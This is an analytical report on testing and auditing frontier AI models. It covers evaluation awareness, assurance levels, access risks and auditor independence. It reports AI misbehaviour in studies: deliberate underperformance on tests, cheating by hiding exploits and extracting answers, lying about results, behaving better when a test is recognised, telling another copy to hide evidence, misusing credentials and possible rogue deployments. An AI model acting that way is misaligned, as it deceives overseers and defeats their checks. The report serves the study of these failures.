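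Live internet access is therefore best kept for questions that neither a sealed copy nor a simulation can answer. Even then, testers should limit the model to systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and someone who can stop the run should be watching. If testers cannot enforce those limits, they should use a less realistic test and report that it may understate what the model can do.

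## What behavioural tests can show when a model may recognise them

A behavioural test gives a model a task and records what it does. Even a well-contained test can mislead, because the model may behave differently outside it. If the model breaks into a test network once, without a leaked answer, the testers know it has the skill. If it fails 500 times, it may lack the skill, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the model may have held back.

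Misconduct is likewise easier to prove than to rule out. One falsified log proves that a model sometimes falsifies logs. But a model that does so only when it expects nobody to check would falsify none in a test it recognised. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, therefore matters most for claims that something is absent.

### When a score understates the model

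Testers under-elicit a capability when they fail to draw out what a model can do. They may give it vague instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and an attacker could later correct any of these. More effort by the testers usually helps.

Testing effort helps less if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study that tested for this with a quiz in which the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that its o3 model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples after one stage of training and in 10.8% by its release.

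The researchers also reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. During training, the model's reasoning about the test increased significantly only in the original version, where it had a reason to do badly. Safety frameworks create a similar incentive, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities leads to restrictions.

### One test with three results

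Models can also score above their ability by cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

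METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
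|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

If a model cheats on a task, scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, but scoring the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

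METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have thought that its own test was enough to support that judgement.

### What a clean result is worth

Clean test results are evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but no number of them can prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would catch a model that had one.

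If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) have a hidden tendency to sabotage their users' work, a test that catches 80% of such models and never flags a sound one will catch 40 and pass 960. Ten of those 960 have the tendency, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 5% to about 1%.

Now suppose that the models recognise the test and hide the tendency in 90% of the cases it would otherwise have caught. The test catches only four models, and 46 of the 996 that pass have the tendency. A clean result leaves the probability that a model has the tendency at about 4.6%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

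The general formula, for a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, is

Pr(hidden tendency | clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Hiding reduces *d* from 0.8 to 0.08. More testing helps only if the new test can detect what the first one missed. A second, independent test with 80% detection would cut the 1% to about 0.2%, but models that hid from the first test may also hide from a similar one. The auditor therefore needs to know how often models recognise tests and how they behave when they do.

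### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise tests is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which ones came from tests. They measured the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

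Under-elicitation affects this measurement too. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

A model's written reasoning shows what it considers unprompted. OpenAI tracked o3's reasoning through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The share of samples in which the reasoning described the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. That share stayed at zero in capability tests. More general reasoning about graders and monitors outside the task's scenario increased in both kinds of test.

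A model's written reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing that down. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, the share of samples with reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% after the capability training to 2.7% at release, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

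Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In each model, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in the layer where it worked best. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test showed no sign of awareness.

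Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor did but could often distinguish them from real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

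### What models do when they recognise one

Models can behave worse in a test than in use, although the more obvious worry is that they behave better. OpenAI compared six models' performance in a test called "Respecting warnings" with their performance in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

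The models described 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases as tests, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. How they interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they interpreted the test as being about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

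*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, behaved better when told it was being tested, as expected. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

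In a separate set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat only rarely. The graders flagged a few cases, and peralice first suspected that these were mistakes because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had lied about the numbers in its code.

A developer can change a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, rather than its prompt, while it runs. This method is called steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests. The model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it to do so. This is better evidence than a count of how often a model mentions tests, because it shows how behaviour changes when awareness weakens.

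Anthropic's published results don't always show how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic judged that the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 were only modest. For Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal evidence suggested awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from the behavioural audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair, since readers cannot tell from the 43% whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

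Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI replays anonymised real conversations, but the model can notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses. OpenAI also warns that a new generation of models may recognise a test that the previous one found realistic. It therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and use, and with adversarial audits (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). In those audits, AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

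Better test results could be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because OpenAI would probably also have noticed worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI shared already involved a model telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

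### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now rely on behavioural tests for claims that such tests cannot support. They call the result fragile assurance. A claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

They use the term "audit gap" for the mismatch between the access to a model that a law or policy implicitly assumes and the access that independent checkers can normally get. They looked for this gap in 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and other governance documents from 13 jurisdictions since 2019. The other four, included for comparison, are an older international recommendation, a United Nations resolution, a vetoed Californian bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. In the seven cases they discuss most closely,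 checkers never had enough access to check every kind of claim.

The argument about evidence is sound, because the auditor in the example of the 1,000 models could not learn the rate of hiding from the clean results. The claim about what governments demand is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu report that California's SB-53 requires developers to publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. They infer that this presupposes proof that a model has no hidden objectives. But a developer could report that it looked for hidden objectives, found none and cannot rule them out.

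Their ratings also involve judgement. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that deciding what access a checker should have is partly normative. Their main finding held when they changed five disputed ratings, but this did not test whether a law's assumptions can be inferred from its requirements.

Seth and Sankarapu rate Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, best in their comparison because it mostly covers narrower properties, such as bias, for which they accept behavioural tests. They want laws to separate claims about these properties from claims that a hidden property is absent, which seems right even if one disagrees with their ratings.

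Some researchers would avoid the second kind of claim altogether, and propose controls that limit the harm a model can do even if it has a hidden objective. A tester doesn't need to know a model's objective to check whether it can send money without a person's approval. Seth and Sankarapu reply that because such controls may fail, they complement evidence about the model but do not replace it.

### Evidence from inside the model

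An auditor who can read a model's activations has evidence that the model's answers may not reveal. The usual tool is a linear probe, like the classifier Heidari and colleagues used. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. However, the researchers in that study knew which responses were deceptive. If deception were rare, most alarms would be false even at that 1% rate, as with filters for malicious requests.

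A probe can also find a pattern that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Activation patching tests for this by replacing some activations with those from a different input and checking whether the behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues ran a similar check by steering models towards the "test" pattern. The models then mentioned tests more often, so the pattern had some effect. But the pattern's strength without steering hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. An auditor should therefore be cautious about drawing strong conclusions from a probe's score on a single prompt.

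Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training can show where a property came from. Heidari and colleagues did this for the two Olmo models, whose developers publish these versions. The distinction between tests and ordinary use was present before any fine-tuning, so safety training had not created it. It became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning and then remained stable. An outsider could make this comparison for a closed model only if the developer provided the earlier versions.

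In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a blind game to test whether this kind of access helps an audit. Teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data.

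In 2026, AuditBench compared auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, and an Anthropic exercise showed that an audit before release can catch an overt saboteur. This is weaker evidence that an audit would catch a model that conceals its aims well. As with planted backdoors, researchers can measure detection only when they already know what there is to find.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that would combine probes, patching and comparisons between training stages. An independent checker would repeat the developer's analysis inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed. An outside body could set the minimum scores, and the checker would publish the result even if the analysis failed. They think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching on the largest models is not.

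If a developer knows which probes the auditor will use, it could train the model to pass them, much as Khilar trained backdoored models to escape a detector. OpenAI warns that training against probes or written reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection. An auditor should therefore keep some probes secret from the developer and ask for training records that show whether anyone trained the model against the rest.

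## Third-party audits and the confidence they give

An auditor can request training records or keep some probes secret only if the developer has agreed to an audit. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside testers had only the access of an ordinary customer. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and some developers did not name their testers. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring deeper access than a customer has, and conclusions that the company cannot unduly influence.

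### From the claim to the public summary

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check the earlier claim that version 4 of its model, with all filters on, withstands 40 hours of expert effort. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit, even if specialists do parts of it. The lead auditor and the developer first agree in a contract which claims, risks and parts of the business the audit will cover. The auditor should be free to widen this scope. Otherwise, an auditor hired to check only the website might notice that programmers can reach the same model without the filters, but have no right to investigate.

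Before testing begins, the auditor writes down the questions, the measures and what will count as success.

The access agreement sets out what the auditors may see, how they may use and store it, and who settles disputes. Brundage and colleagues also want the company to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions without consent. The auditor can add distinctive text, called canary data, to the questions and use it later to check whether a model was trained on them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the claim, as financial auditors do.

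Next, the auditor collects documents and logs and interviews staff. These sources can conflict, as when a release checklist records that the security team approved version 4 but the team remembers approving an earlier one. The auditor then confirms that the system under test has the same settings as the one customers use, repeats some of the developer's tests, and runs new ones.

The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. If it says the testers attacked an outdated version, the auditor can check and may have to repeat the test. The company may also disagree with the auditor's judgement, for example by arguing that no real criminal would spend 40 hours on an attack. The auditor can record that objection without changing the conclusion.

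The final report states the audit's scope, anything left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. The company's board and relevant executives get the full text, and in some cases regulators do too. The public gets a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Companies can usually fix faults before an audit is published, which is good for safety but makes the published results look better than the auditor's initial findings. A useful summary would therefore include both the faults the auditor first found and those that remained.

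### What METR saw and who controlled publication

Evaluations by outside organisations are usually narrower. In the Frontier Model Forum's examples, METR uses its own sets of tasks to measure whether a model could do AI research by itself, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such work can be rigorous, but it covers only the model. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did not measure how well OpenAI guarded the weights.

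METR has also reviewed developers' written safety arguments, which is closer to an audit. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR published the review on 12 March, too late to affect the release. It had read two versions of Anthropic's report and promised to update its review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

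In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of a broader Anthropic report that covers the risks of models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public evidence from the earlier sabotage review: five passages missing from the public sabotage report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use this material to find a gap in the developer's reasoning. But if the developer had left out an unfavorable test result, the reviewer would probably learn of it only if a document or an answer revealed it.

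METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month from 16 February. METR tested the companies' internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and received non-public information, including how the companies used the models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. METR could not have supported this conclusion by testing only released products.

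METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR (2026), the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers have to trust METR wherever its conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR took no payment beyond free use of the companies' models.

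### What each kind of access allows

In May 2026, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report on how to give outside evaluators access safely. The report places grey-box access (seeing or changing some of a model's internals) between black-box and white-box access. Documents and interviews deserve a separate category, because they answer questions that even full access to a model cannot.

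| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether an attack works, and whether the model shows a particular skill | Whether customers get the same version, and whether the developer left out bad results |
| Documents and staff | Whether the conclusions follow from the tests, and whether staff describe the process as the policy does | Whether the systems work as the documents describe, unless the auditor also tests them |
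| Partial internals, such as raw reasoning, the scores for possible next words, or limited fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out a hidden skill, and whether two services seem to run the same model | Most of the model's internal activity, and anything recorded only in the full weights |
| Full weights, with training data and records | Whether known kinds of backdoor or deceptive activity show up, and whether training records match the model | Whether a well-hidden backdoor remains, and whether the company has another model it did not disclose |

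Deeper access to a model doesn't always give more confidence in a claim. For example, an auditor who had the full weights for a week still could not tell whether managers had overruled the safety team, while one with only documents and interviews might find out in a day.

### What access puts at risk

Developers have reason to hesitate before giving auditors a copy of a closed model's weights. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A careless auditor could cause a similar leak.

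Hurel and colleagues map such dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its rows list kinds of access, such as reading a model's internals or seeing its training data, and its columns list kinds of harm, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. A cell is rated "high" if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" if the access helps substantially, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

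Letting an auditor read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because the auditor may be able to copy the weights. Letting someone change the internals is the most dangerous kind of access. It is rated high risk for several harms, including tampering, since that person could insert a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Access to training data is rated high risk because it could help a rival reconstruct the model's capabilities. Even sharing test results is rated high risk for accidental exposure, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would be useful to criminals.

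Query access has a high rating for jailbreaks, but developers often hire testers to find jailbreaks, and any customer can query a released model. The added risk comes mostly from giving testers an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off. The ratings describe how much access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and the workshops included people from AI developers as well as evaluators.

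Different protections deal with different risks:

- **Secure rooms and on-site review.** Auditors work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers that cannot export files. This makes copying the weights much harder, but auditors can still remember what they have read. In company mergers, "clean teams" see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI developer can similarly divide sensitive material among auditors, so that no one person sees all of it.
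- **Remote enclaves.** An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test questions, and each receives only the agreed results. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.
- **Limits on accounts.** Auditors log in with hardware keys, and their access expires automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend such measures at every level, because a stolen password or a forgotten account makes any other access more dangerous.

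An auditor who needs to fine-tune a model can use an isolated copy that the developer never deploys. This removes most of the risk of tampering with the real product, though the copy still needs protection.

The tests also have to stay secret from the developer. On-site review protects this secrecy less well than a well-built enclave, because the auditor uses the developer's computers.

### Four levels of assurance

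Two auditors may both report "no serious problems found" even though one spent three weeks sending queries and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits. The level describes confidence in the finding rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

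| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Can the auditor rule out deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, plus some internal information | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; about $1 million or more | Partial internals, safety documents, sample logs, and staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | No, but the auditor can detect sloppiness and selective use of results |
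| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, all relevant staff and records, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but not very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Yes, for deception large enough to matter |

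The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty".

An AAL-1 audit of version 4 might last three weeks. Testers would attack the model with its filters on, then with them off to see what the filters had been blocking. They could report that they had found no working attack within the agreed 40 hours, but they would largely have to take the company's word that customers get the same version with the same filters.

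At AAL-2, the auditor would compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the public service runs the audited model. The auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and examine its release decisions. Checking only a sample can miss violations, however. In a hypothetical case, the company changes the filters 40 times in a year and skips its approval process for two of the changes. An auditor who examined 10 of the changes at random would miss both violations about 56% of the time (30/40 × 29/39). If the company chose the 10, it could leave both out.

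An AAL-3 auditor would see each change as it happened, and a material change would automatically downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. The company could cheat only by corrupting the monitoring or hiding a system from it. AAL-4 is meant to catch both. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they were running, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for tasks as demanding as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

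Even AAL-4 would not prove that version 4 has no jailbreak, because an auditor who knows exactly which model a company runs can still be unaware of an attack nobody has found. Behavioural tests would also still be limited for models that recognise when they are being tested. The scale measures how far an auditor can trust the evidence from the company, and someone still has to judge whether that evidence supports the claim.

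Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and in January 2026 thought this could become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The hardest problem is completeness, because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. Even a small omission can matter, since an employee can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and switching off a safety feature may take one small edit. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

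They count METR's (2025) review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. That review drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. They concede that some other industries would not accept work at this level as an audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. A company could therefore advertise an "AAL-1 audit" without doing much more than before.

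METR's four-company report is harder to place, but what METR has published about its access suggests an assessment somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The report covers how companies use models internally, which is broader than the single system of AAL-1. But Brundage and colleagues already include reading a model's reasoning at AAL-1, and AAL-2 also requires the auditor to repeat internal tests and verify that the audited models are the ones in use.

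### Why the model is not enough

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger its developer poses. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, some of which occurred in 2026.

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved of a company's many models, which include research versions and internal tools. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed it.

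A model's settings also differ between uses. Anthropic's filters for biological misuse were off for contractors' traffic for almost a year, but an auditor testing them through an ordinary account would probably have found them working.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might refuse a direct request to write an attack but help when a program splits the work into many requests that each look harmless.

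A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights or training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

They therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. If the declared uses of the company's chips leave a large amount of computing power unaccounted for, the company may have hidden a training run, or it may just keep poor records. Management matters partly because it affects how far auditors can trust the other evidence. For example, they should be more sceptical of safety reports if the people who write them lose their bonuses when a launch slips.

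A wider audit on the same budget examines each part less closely. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided the auditors state what they assume about the rest. A narrow audit is enough for the claim about version 4, but a customer who wants to know whether the developer is safe to depend on needs the wider one.

### When to call in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, is more cautious about outside assessment. It considers such assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, when safeguards are new, and when testing needs specialised or classified knowledge. Outside assessors can confirm the developer's work, test the model by their own methods, or add expertise the company lacks. The Forum says that their assessments complement internal checks but do not replace them,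 and that assessors should receive only the information they need.

Some of this is hard to dispute, since few organisations can audit models well. But if developers call in outsiders mainly when a model seems close to a threshold, the decision to do so depends on their own tests. A company whose tests missed a dangerous skill would be less likely to seek an audit that might reveal it. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending a minimum level of audit for every frontier developer, though some of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from the demand for audits.

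The "minimum necessary" rule causes a similar difficulty, because an auditor often can't know which document matters before reading it. The rule works better as a limit on what auditors may take away than on what they may ask to see.

### The danger of box-ticking

More audits could also add paperwork with little effect on safety. Once a score becomes a target, companies work to improve the score, whether or not the product gets safer (Goodhart's law). Standards for auditors may take years to change, while models gain new abilities within months, so an auditor could confirm every item on an old checklist and miss a new danger.

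To address this worry, Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed but letting auditors choose and update their methods. For example, a standard might require strong evidence that safeguards resist attack without prescribing a list of attacks. Because companies could exploit too much freedom by shopping around for a lenient auditor, they also want a public-interest body to inspect the auditors' work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors reached different conclusions from the same evidence, customers would know not to rely on either until someone had explained the difference.

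A body that oversees auditors is a good answer in principle, but the example Brundage and colleagues give shows its limits. The United States created one for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at Enron, and they acknowledge that the profession still struggles with a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI auditors could easily face the same misunderstanding, especially at AAL-1, where they accept most of the company's statements.

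The proposal is also largely untested. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says his new institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an auditor itself. The pilots would be most informative if two teams audited the same company separately and published where they disagreed.

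## Auditor independence, payment and registration

In most private audits, the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to please the company, even if nobody offers a bribe. When two auditors disagree, the cause may be this incentive or ambiguous evidence.

A hypothetical example shows why an auditor might be lenient. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future fees from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. A harsh report then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing a lenient report, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business, a lenient report costs only $1 million on average. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would reduce the cost of a harsh report. Inspecting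 auditors' work would also help, by making exposure more likely. At a 15% chance of exposure, a lenient report would cost $3 million on average, which is more than the harsh report costs.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. The pressure is more likely to affect small judgements, such as whether 30 hours of attacks is close enough to the agreed 40, or whether a fault is serious enough to mention in the public summary.

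### An experiment on polluting factories

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

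Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Because plants were chosen at random for the new system, the difference almost certainly came from the reform. But the reform changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much random assignment of auditors, pooled payment or repeat readings would achieve alone.

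AI audits are also harder to recheck than audits of chimneys. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been less skilful or less lucky rather than dishonest. Inspectors could more easily check the auditor's records to see whether it ran every test it reported, chose its own samples and recorded every successful attack.

### What changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for audit work and about $27 million for other services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. Most of its money comes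 from a levy on public companies, so it does not depend on the audit firms' support.

The act let companies keep paying their own auditors, but required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

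Assigning auditors at random addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because an auditor can't win repeat business by being lenient. This is harder to arrange for AI developers than for factories, since an auditor may need security clearance, specialist knowledge of biological weapons or access to trade secrets. An outside body could draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms and let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest, such as an auditor that also works for a rival.

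Pooled funding can work with or without random assignment of auditors. If six developers each paid $2 million a year into a fund (an invented figure), the fund could hire and pay all their auditors. A developer that disliked its report could not withhold the fee, but it could still press the fund to drop that auditor. The fund's managers would therefore need some independence from developers too.

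Cooling-off periods matter because auditors and developers recruit the same specialists, and someone auditing a developer they hope to join may not want to embarrass it. A long ban on such moves would protect the audit's independence but might drive people away from auditing, where the pay is probably lower.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but also the weakest, because it tells readers about a conflict without removing it. METR, for example, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's models for free in the Hugging Face investigation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article posted on a California state senator's page, adds that the model METR used came from the same family as those in the attack. Readers can take both facts into account, but METR still depended on OpenAI for the tools of the investigation.

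### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets an auditor apply for a state credential as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Illinois requires audits, but neither California law does.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
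| Whom it covers | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Auditors who want the IVO credential |
| What the auditor submits | Contact details, certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure | Evidence of its competence, and the tests and methods it proposes to use |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result |
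| Penalty for misconduct | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcer | Suspension or loss of the credential |
| Deadline in the law | Register open by 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered auditors begins | Application rules and criteria ready by 1 January 2028 |

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An audit of whether a large developer followed its published safety framework would probably count, because California already requires such frameworks. Contracted testing of a model's hacking skill might not count, so some of the most important testing could remain outside the register.

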